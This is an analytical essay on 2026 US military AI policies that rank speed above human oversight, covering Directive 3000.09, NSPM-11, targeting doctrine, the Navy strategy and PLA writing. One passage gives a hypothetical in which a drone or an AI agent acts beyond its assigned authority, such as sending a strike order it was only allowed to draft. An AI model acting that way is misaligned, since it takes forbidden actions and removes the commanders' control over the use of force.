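# Military AI strategies that put speed before human oversight, and the risks they trade

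## What speed-first strategies are and which checks they loosen

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, propose targets, plan operations and steer drones. They must decide how thoroughly to check a system before it enters service and before each use. A speed-first strategy treats delay as the larger risk and loosens these checks to field systems sooner. The clearest example is the January 2026 AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

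President Trump took a similar approach for the military and the intelligence agencies in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Hegseth gave the reasoning on 30 September 2026, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

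### Ten strikes a day or a hundred

Suppose a headquarters has twenty staff-hours a day to examine proposed strikes. If a full review takes two hours, the staff can examine ten cases a day. If software finds the targets, assembles the files and suggests the weapons, and the staff spends only twelve minutes on each case, it can get through a hundred.

The extra ninety may be worth a great deal. A mobile missile launcher that moves every half hour will be gone before a two-hour review ends, and it will go on firing at the headquarters' own troops. An opponent who expects to lose launchers ten times faster may also decide not to attack. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by persuading the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

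The risk is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Say that one proposal in twenty is wrong, because the truck is civilian or the building has changed hands. Full review catches four wrong proposals in five, and the twelve-minute review catches one in five. If N is the number of proposals, p the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong ones that review catches, then

wrong strikes per day = N × p × (1 − c).

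At the slow pace this gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 wrong strikes a day, or one every ten days. At the fast pace it gives 100 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 a day. Wrong strikes have risen fortyfold, while total strikes have risen about tenfold. To get back to one wrong strike every ten days without slowing down, the headquarters would need software that errs once in 800 proposals. Much of the dispute over speed-first strategies is about the real values of p and c, and about what the launchers do while the staff is still reading.

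Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same location. He authorised his Ranger platoon to fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants AI only to inform such decisions, never to make them. This is one case, told by the man responsible, but it suggests a use of AI that the choice between ten and a hundred leaves out. The headquarters could use its software to raise c instead of N. Some targeting experts hope for this, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV. For instance, an automatic comparison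 with public maps could flag an anomaly for a person to check.

### The kill chain and the person's place in it

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly divide it into six: find, fix (pin down the position), track, target (choose a weapon and obtain approval), engage, and assess.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. It works in the earlier steps of the chain and does not fire weapons. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreement on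 what the term means.

Writers usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and stop the system, and a human out of the loop does neither.

The directive's categories match these only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while an operator stands ready to stop the engagement. The difference is how specific the operator's choice was. An operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but a weapon sent out with only the instruction to attack tanks of a certain model is autonomous.

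### How a person can be in the loop and decide nothing

Under the same definitions, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which target to engage. Software may find, track, identify and rank the targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot. The operator's decision is then the only human control, and it can involve very little judgment.

The officer in the fast headquarters sees the hundred proposals that the software ranked highest and none of those it discarded. Each file contains the evidence that led the software to its proposal, and she has no separate feed to check it against. She has twelve minutes. If her commander measures the cell by strikes per day, every refusal counts against her. She is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. She may approve all hundred. A person would then have authorised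 every strike, but c would be zero and the results would be the same as without her review.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the US National Defense University, locate the loss of control earlier in the decision chain. AI systems determine which data count, which patterns get priority and which options reach the commander, so the commander judges only what the software has already selected. The essay offers no measurements, but its reasoning holds even for an officer with plenty of time, since she cannot weigh an option that never reached her.

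A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but that could be true of both headquarters. How often reviewers refuse a proposal, and whether the ones they refuse are the bad ones, would be better evidence of oversight. The standing US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is also open to interpretation. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the wording did not change between the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the department again left the phrase undefined.

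### The four checks

Four kinds of check can keep an AI system from contributing to a wrong strike. Different people apply them, at different times.

Supplier limits are restrictions that the company that makes a model places on its use. Anthropic, an AI developer whose tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, has insisted that humans make the final decision to use force because it considers the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. An "any lawful use" contract term removes such limits by letting the military use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law permits.

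Testing shows how a system behaves before it is fielded and lives depend on it. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be tested in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and tested again when their software changes.

Legal and policy reviewers assess whether a weapon can comply with the law of war and, if so, whether the government wants it. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attack, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the procedure in cases of urgent military need.

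The last check is the operator's judgement at the moment of use. For example, an officer can call off an approved strike if children walk into the street after the earlier checks are done.

In the headquarters example, testing lowers p, or at least lets the staff measure it. The operator's judgement raises c. Supplier limits and legal and policy review instead keep some kinds of strike out of the N entirely.

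"Fewer constraints" can therefore mean removing any of four checks. Without supplier limits, the headquarters may give a model jobs that its maker has ruled out. Without testing, the headquarters relies on a value of p that nobody has measured. Without legal and policy review, no one outside the headquarters asks whether a weapon should be used against a given class of target. Without the operator's judgement, the headquarters strikes every target the software proposes.

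Recent American policies mix these in different proportions. The January 2026 strategy loosens the first two, lets a board waive any part of the third that is not required by statute, and has no rule on the fourth.

Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, speeds up testing and review without abolishing either. It covers these weapons whether or not they use AI. According to the department's announcement, as printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, approving officials are to treat delay as an operational risk. They may give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal review stays, but lawyers should generally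 finish within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The rules on when troops may use the weapons do not change. The memorandum does put some pressure on officials to approve requests, since anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the guidance.

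NSPM-11 restricts suppliers most. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that it directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. According to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, the memorandum also bars vendors from disabling or modifying a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. The same summary lists rigorous testing throughout and commanders' responsibility at every level, so two of the other checks remain on paper.

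The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain answerable for compliance with the law of war. NDTV presents this shift as a vision of future targeting, and the Pentagon denies that its AI selects or strikes targets autonomously today.

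Some checks have become more explicit. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon software instruction, "Accelerated Mission Software", that took effect on 8 September 2026. Under the instruction, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

### What "alignment" means to a commander

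Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend, including staying within its authority. The closest military parallel is a subordinate who understands the commander's intent and keeps to it. Hegseth wrote that the department must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment", a phrase that could cover several problems needing different remedies.

The simplest kind of failure is error. The system does its assigned job in conditions its makers foresaw but gets it wrong, for example by labeling a bus as a troop carrier. Testers can measure how often this happens and compare the rate with human analysts'. A commander can then decide whether the rate is tolerable.

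Unpredictability is harder to accept, because a rate measured in tests may not hold in battle. The directive lists jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and unforeseen situations among the causes of failure. It also requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning conduct that no one designed in. Ramos contrasts open sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a city street, where a person at a window may be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. He believes that no amount of data will close that gap. This is a soldier's judgement, not a test result, but even someone who expects the gap to close needs evidence from city streets before relying there on a rate measured in open sky.

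A system may also act beyond its assigned authority. For example, a drone ordered to attack vehicles in one valley until noon might follow a convoy into the next valley at half past twelve, or an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) with permission to draft a strike order might also send it. Greater accuracy does not prevent this, since an accurate drone can still hit a vehicle it had no authority to choose. To address this, the directive requires the weapon to be built to complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or return to the operator for further input.

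The older policy also accepted some risk. The Department of Defense defined minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and added that this did not mean never engaging targets. The two approaches differ over how much evidence about a system a commander should have before accepting that risk.

### Chronology, 2012 to January 2026

- 21 November 2012: Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the first version of the directive
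- 12 February 2019: the department's AI strategy, in Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019)
- 21 February 2020: AI Ethical Principles
- 25 January 2023: revised Directive 3000.09
- November 2023: Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, on the Replicator drone programme
- October 2024: National Security Memorandum 25, the predecessor of NSPM-11 according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026)
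- 9 January 2026: *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, one of three memoranda of that date in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026)

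## What United States strategy documents say about speed and control

Hegseth's six-page memorandum of 9 January 2026 is mostly about management. He orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and names seven projects to set the pace. In Swarm Forge, elite combat units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader, six months to arrange a first demonstration with users, and monthly progress reports to senior officials.

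### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

In the Department of War memorandum, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His reason is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He does not estimate either risk or define alignment. He also does not limit the claim to certain kinds of system, so it covers an assistant that drafts travel orders as well as an agent that helps carry out strikes.

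There is a case for such bluntness. Officials are rarely blamed for losses that a rejected system might have prevented, but they answer for the failures of systems they approve. A secretary who thinks this has made the whole department too cautious may want to push everyone to accept more risk. But subordinates also need to know when to stop, and the ranking gives them no threshold.

Hegseth also expects speed to fix some of the flaws. He wants operators to use AI and to report problems within days, so that "failure accelerates learning and improvement". This is a serious argument for fielding early, because users find faults that testers miss. It works best where failures do little harm and are easy to notice. A planner soon notices that an assistant has invented a map reference, but commanders may never learn that a truck they destroyed was civilian.

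The chief digital and AI officer must get suppliers' latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Security approval, integration with military software and any testing must fit into those 30 days. If a thorough test takes six weeks, the office must either miss the deadline or deploy the model before the results are in, unless the supplier provides it early. Hegseth justifies the deadline by saying that the models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If he is right, a long delay leaves troops with a worse model. But staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong must learn this again for each new one.

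His order to eliminate "blockers" lists data sharing, authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network), test and evaluation, certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". This could mean that he wants to remove whatever slows testing down, or, more strongly, that he sees testing itself as an obstacle. The word "other" favours the stronger reading, since it places testing among the policies that inhibit experimentation and fielding. He also tells officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

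The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in statute. The board cannot waive operational tests of major weapon programmes before full production, because Congress requires them. Much else is department policy, including the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Hegseth does not mention the directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive that review. The directive has its own waiver procedure, in which the Deputy Secretary makes the final decision. The under secretary, who is charged with removing barriers, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

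Hegseth also gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department must use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This demand is central to its dispute with Anthropic. Once a supplier accepts the clause, the remaining limits on use are the law and the department's own rules, which the department can change.

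The memorandum's unclassified text does not address human judgement over the use of force. A classified annex covers some special initiatives and may address it. The memorandum does not repeal Directive 3000.09 or any other weapons policy, but it requires the chief digital and AI officer to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

### How earlier policy handled the four checks

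The 2023 directive reprints the five AI Ethical Principles of February 2020. "Responsible" means that staff exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the AI they use. "Equitable" means that the department tries to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff can understand and audit the methods and documentation. "Reliable" means that systems are tested within explicit, well-defined uses for as long as they are in service. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

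The Department of Defense's 2023 *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* already emphasized speed in its subtitle, "Accelerating Decision Advantage". One of its goals was to both strengthen governance and remove policy barriers. It placed "responsible AI" at the top of a hierarchy of needs, with good data at the base.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, also warned that the United States could lose ground to competitors if it failed to adopt AI with "responsible speed". Its formal title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, refers both to harnessing AI for national security and to fostering its "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". A companion framework prohibited agencies from using AI in some ways and required extra precautions for "high-impact" uses.

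| Check | 2020 principles | 2023 adoption strategy | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | January 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier limits | No rule | No rule | No ban on them; the government adds its own list of forbidden uses | Requires models free of limits on lawful military use, and "any lawful use" contracts |
| Testing | Testing within defined uses, throughout service | Keeps the 2020 principles; favours constant revision with users | Voluntary government tests of frontier models before release; minimum tests for high-impact uses | Names testing and certification in its order on "blockers"; sets a 30-day deadline for new models |
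| Legal and policy review | Auditable methods, but no approval procedure | Aims to strengthen governance and remove policy barriers | Risk assessments for high-impact uses | Board may waive non-statutory requirements |
| Operator's judgement | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; ability to switch systems off | Keeps the 2020 principles | Human oversight of high-impact uses; a human in the loop for nuclear decisions | No rule in the unclassified text |

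The January memorandum differs most from its predecessors in the first row. In the other rows, it mostly changes the order of priorities. Earlier officials asked for both speed and safeguards and left their staff to reconcile them, whereas Hegseth told his staff which should take priority.

The older commitments were also weaker in practice than on paper. A 2021 memorandum turned the ethical principles into six tenets on topics such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but the tenets were not binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that project teams do not always follow them closely.

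### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

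The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, since it sets out how officials may approve such weapons. A commander could choose the area, the hours and the class of target, launch the weapon and have no further part in the attack. The system complies if the three reviewing officials think those earlier choices involve enough judgement for that weapon in that setting. This flexibility is useful because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell how little human involvement would break the rule.

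Other requirements are more concrete. Operators must be able to see what the system is doing and know how to activate and deactivate its functions. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. Before formal development, the reviewing officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must confirm that tests have covered realistic conditions, that someone will monitor the system for changes in its data and surroundings, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. A legal review must also be complete before fielding.

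Four groups of weapons skip the senior review, although the directive's testing rules still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
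- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment, such as jammers.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if a change to its algorithms takes it outside what the officials approved. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the 30-day deadline. If a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) helped an autonomous weapon choose targets, each replacement model might need a new review before fielding. Officials could avoid that by finding that the new model does not "substantially differ" from the old one, but they would need test results to support the finding.

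Much of the AI in the January memorandum lies outside the directive, which does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. A decision-support system that ranks a hundred targets for an officer therefore needs no senior review, even if she approves all hundred. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan disagrees and thinks the Pentagon's definitions need no overhaul. The wider definition would bring senior review to where AI already shapes most decisions, but it could also send every update of a widely used program to three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon.

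### NSPM-11's four pillars

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the earlier memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 has four pillars. "Adoption" means removing unnecessary barriers and giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". "Adaptation" means fitting commercial and open-source AI from several suppliers to the government's needs. "Assurance" covers testing and requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Accountability" forbids using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

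Steerability, one of two terms under assurance that bear on control, is defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Five months after Hegseth told the department to accept imperfect alignment, the president made steerability a condition of adoption. The two orders are compatible because neither specifies how much alignment or steerability is enough. A contractor could show that a model usually follows instructions and claim to satisfy both.

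Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A system with a human on the loop, who supervises it and can intervene, would meet the definition. So might a system whose software an analyst adjusts each morning after reviewing the night's strikes. Correction afterwards may be enough for a program that sorts imagery, but it comes too late for people hit by a mistaken strike.

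The accountability pillar is narrower than its name suggests. It keeps commanders at every level responsible for "these obligations", which are free speech, privacy and other civil liberties. The White House memorandum explicitly mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with little regard for it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes even the civil-liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

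Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the four pillars, and the requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, but its head must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The assurance pillar bars suppliers from disabling or modifying a fielded system without federal approval. The military reason is that no commander wants a model to refuse tasks during an operation because of a decision by the company that made it. But the rule also removes one way to stop a faulty system, because a supplier that discovered a dangerous flaw could not materially change the model until an official agreed.

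NSPM-11 also rescinds the guidance associated with NSM-25. That appears to include the companion framework, which lists forbidden and high-impact uses. Trump gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Either could restore some of those limits.

### The revision due on 3 September 2026

Trump gave Hegseth the same 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered him to review it every year, so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". He did not say whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" should stay in the directive.

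Searches up to 2 December 2026 found no published revision, so the 2023 version is the latest one known. An unpublished revision may exist. The Joint Staff, for example, approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the public learned of it only when Bloomberg reported on it in late June.

The order started an argument in Washington before any text existed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts this "relatively obscure" document at the centre of a dispute over whether the government has adequate guardrails for dropping bombs with AI. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, worried that a revision could speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

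Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, one was how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops. Another was whether an adversary might cause or exploit an accident with an autonomous weapon to make a host country withdraw permission for US bases or overflights. This second risk weakens the case for speed, because losing bases would slow US forces down.

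The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), so more weapons will soon come under whichever version is in force.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The latest public version dates from 2018. Outsiders know about the April 2026 revision only from Bloomberg, whose journalists reviewed the document and quoted parts of it.

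Its new chapter on the future goes further than the January memorandum. The chapter states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, raise the tempo of operations, and improve accuracy by comparing data from several platforms to check that a target is what it seems.

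The same document warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines". The document does not supply those guidelines. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. According to NDTV, the Joint Staff replied that the revision took several years and drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future conflict. A spokesperson called both the AI chapter and new material on reducing civilian harm key updates.

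The sentence about completely autonomous systems is a forecast, hedged with "may", and does not authorise any weapon. But forecasts in doctrine influence what the services buy and train for. This one also identifies a need for ethical rules before full autonomy arrives, and the revised Directive 3000.09 was the obvious place for them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* makes the same connection, noting the 90-day order alongside the missing guidance.

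### The Navy's "Mean Time to Effect"

The Department of the Navy, which also oversees the Marine Corps, adopted Hegseth's ranking in its own seven-page strategy. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed the strategy, and the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced it on 14 July. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the strategy repeats the claim about imperfect alignment almost word for word as part of a "wartime" approach to risk.

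The Navy's plan describes a five-step cycle. Sensors and weapons collect data, networks carry it to where staff can process it, software labels it and controls access, engineers and AI tools analyse it, and units test and use the result. The outcomes then return to the cycle as new data. MeriTalk notes that each step depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to find where work is getting stuck.

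The main measure of success is "Mean Time to Effect", the average time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. If the data behind response i arrived at time a_i and the response came at time b_i, then for n responses

Mean Time to Effect = [(b_1 − a_1) + … + (b_n − a_n)] ÷ n.

This measure matters in combat. If enemy drones change their radio frequency on Monday, a fleet that adapts its jammers by Tuesday will lose fewer ships than one that adapts in March. The strategy uses this measure because it predicts that the side that learns faster will dominate a long war.

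This measure is much less informative about strikes. In the earlier example of a headquarters with a hundred proposals, if everything except review takes one hour, cutting review from two hours to twelve minutes reduces the time to effect from three hours to one hour and twelve minutes. That is a 60 per cent improvement, but wrong strikes rise from 0.1 a day to 4. A strike on a civilian truck counts as a fast effect. When an officer rightly refuses a proposal, there is no strike, so the average excludes her work unless the Navy records the refusal as a response.

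The Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* that the Navy judges AI projects on cost and operational effectiveness as well as speed. In the same interview, he hopes to get the time taken to observe, orient, decide and act down to "infinitesimally small numbers". That would suit a jammer, but for a strike on a building, the time he wants to shorten includes the operator's judgement.

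Cao's strategy also pushes decisions about risk down to the lowest level. An AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, will approve in advance some wartime changes to data sharing, classification and authority to deploy AI, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The council can consider these changes more carefully than a captain under fire because it has more time, but it must decide without knowing which model the ship will be running or how the enemy will have adapted.

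### Which risks the texts assert, measure and omit

All these documents treat slowness as dangerous, but none of the public ones estimates how great the danger is. Hegseth points to a race. Trump says that competitors continued to deploy AI and autonomous weapons while American bureaucracy held adoption back. The targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances. These claims may well be right, and classified assessments may support them. But readers of the public texts cannot tell how many lives or ships would be lost because of a six-month delay, or whether delaying a drone swarm would do as much harm as delaying a program that schedules repairs.

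Hegseth ordered monthly figures on how quickly the department's leading projects deploy AI, along with measures of how much people use the systems and how they affect missions. Funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. He also told budget officials to review exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. The Decoder, citing Business Insider, reports that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025. One Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. That is an enormous gain if the faster plan is as good as the old one, but the reported times don't measure the plan's quality.

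Officials could define "mission impact" to include errors, but the January memorandum does not require figures on the share of AI proposals that are wrong, how often reviewers refuse one, or how many people a mistaken strike kills. In the terms of the headquarters example, the department counts N every month and leaves measuring p and c to whoever runs the tests. NSPM-11 may improve matters, because it gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI. Better records would also help. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's September software instruction requires development teams to log which models and versions they used to generate or test code, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source.

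Neither the January memorandum nor NSPM-11 discusses whether faster systems could make a crisis harder to control. Directive 3000.09 comes closer because it has rules against "unintended engagements", but it covers each weapon separately and has no procedure for situations in which two armed forces both field fast weapons.

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 puts speed into policy in another way. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This leaves room for an officer defending an airfield from an approaching drone to decide that delay is much worse, and for one considering whether to fire a new interceptor over a crowded suburb to decide the opposite.

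## What other militaries and international agreements say

Trump justified NSPM-11 partly by claiming that America's competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". In June 2026, Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* included the blunter claim that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans with AI. If this is right, every check on American systems is a disadvantage that America's competitors don't share. The White House gave no examples in the memorandum, though it may have secret evidence. There is a good deal of public evidence about what Chinese officers write, less about what they buy, and very little about how Chinese or Russian weapons behave in the field.

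### What Chinese doctrine expects of speed

In 2020 Xi Jinping set out three steps for modernising the People's Liberation Army (PLA). "Mechanization" supplies modern weapons, "informatization" connects them and collects their data, and "intelligentization" uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) treat the integration of AI as the key to intelligentization. They read more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. The main theme was the kill chain, which the Chinese writers want AI to make faster, larger in scale and cheaper, and one major general wrote of "instant kills".

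The PLA's concept of intelligentized war is doctrine only in a loose sense. As of Bresnick's 2024 review, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA had released no official guidance on how it means to fight such a war. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* surveyed 52 articles, and most of the writers did not define the term. Scholars have to piece the concept together from newspapers and journals, where officers disagree.

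Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, printed in 2023, of which 132 discussed military AI. Some described three future stages. At first, a commander asks a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and whole operations. In the final stage, AI is used throughout planning and combat and dominates battlefield decisions. The case for reaching that stage relied partly on AI's high scores in the American bar exam and a biology olympiad. These scores are weak evidence because exams don't test performance against an opponent who is trying to deceive.

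The Chinese text that best fits the White House's claim is a study of air warfare by the military author Chai Shan. According to The Washington Times (2026), he expects uncrewed aircraft controlled by AI decision-making systems to lead future air combat, and the US Air Force think tank that translated the study believes it has "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". But the study is a forecast, much like the sentence on "completely autonomous systems" in the Pentagon's targeting doctrine.

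Chinese officers also cite American speed as a reason for China to move faster. After the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, PLA Daily urged the army to integrate AI faster and called the change "inevitable", as Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*. Trump makes the same kind of argument in NSPM-11, citing China's speed as a reason for the US to move faster.

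### What Chinese writers say about human control

The same newspaper has repeatedly said that a human commander makes the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the newspaper's full text from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles explicitly saying that a human has the final decision over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that included this assurance grew only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The usual reason given is a professional one, that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

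Lim counted key phrases and did not interpret each article. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces, decides what PLA Daily may print. His figures therefore show what the army told its officers over eight years, not what those officers believe or do. Still, an army that planned to do without human commanders would have little reason to tell them for eight years that they were irreplaceable.

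Rong and Hu (2025), two professors at China's National Defense University, wrote about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They argue that intelligent weapons lose much of their power to deter if commanders do not let them decide when to fire, but that letting them do so means machines decide who lives. They also fear that AI will favour the attacker so strongly that striking first becomes the best defence. They do not resolve the dilemma, but insist that AI must remain under human control.

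Chinese specialists also doubt that the technology works well enough. Bresnick studied 59 journal papers from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. The writers worried that AI could not tell combatants from civilians, that nobody could explain its recommendations, and that overreliance on it could lead to automation bias or unintended escalation. They were also unhappy with the PLA's data, because some naval records existed only on paper, exercises lacked the intensity of combat, and China had not fought a war in more than four decades. Bresnick picked these papers out of 130 because they discussed obstacles, so the sample overstates how worried Chinese specialists are. Most of the writers still favoured building the systems.

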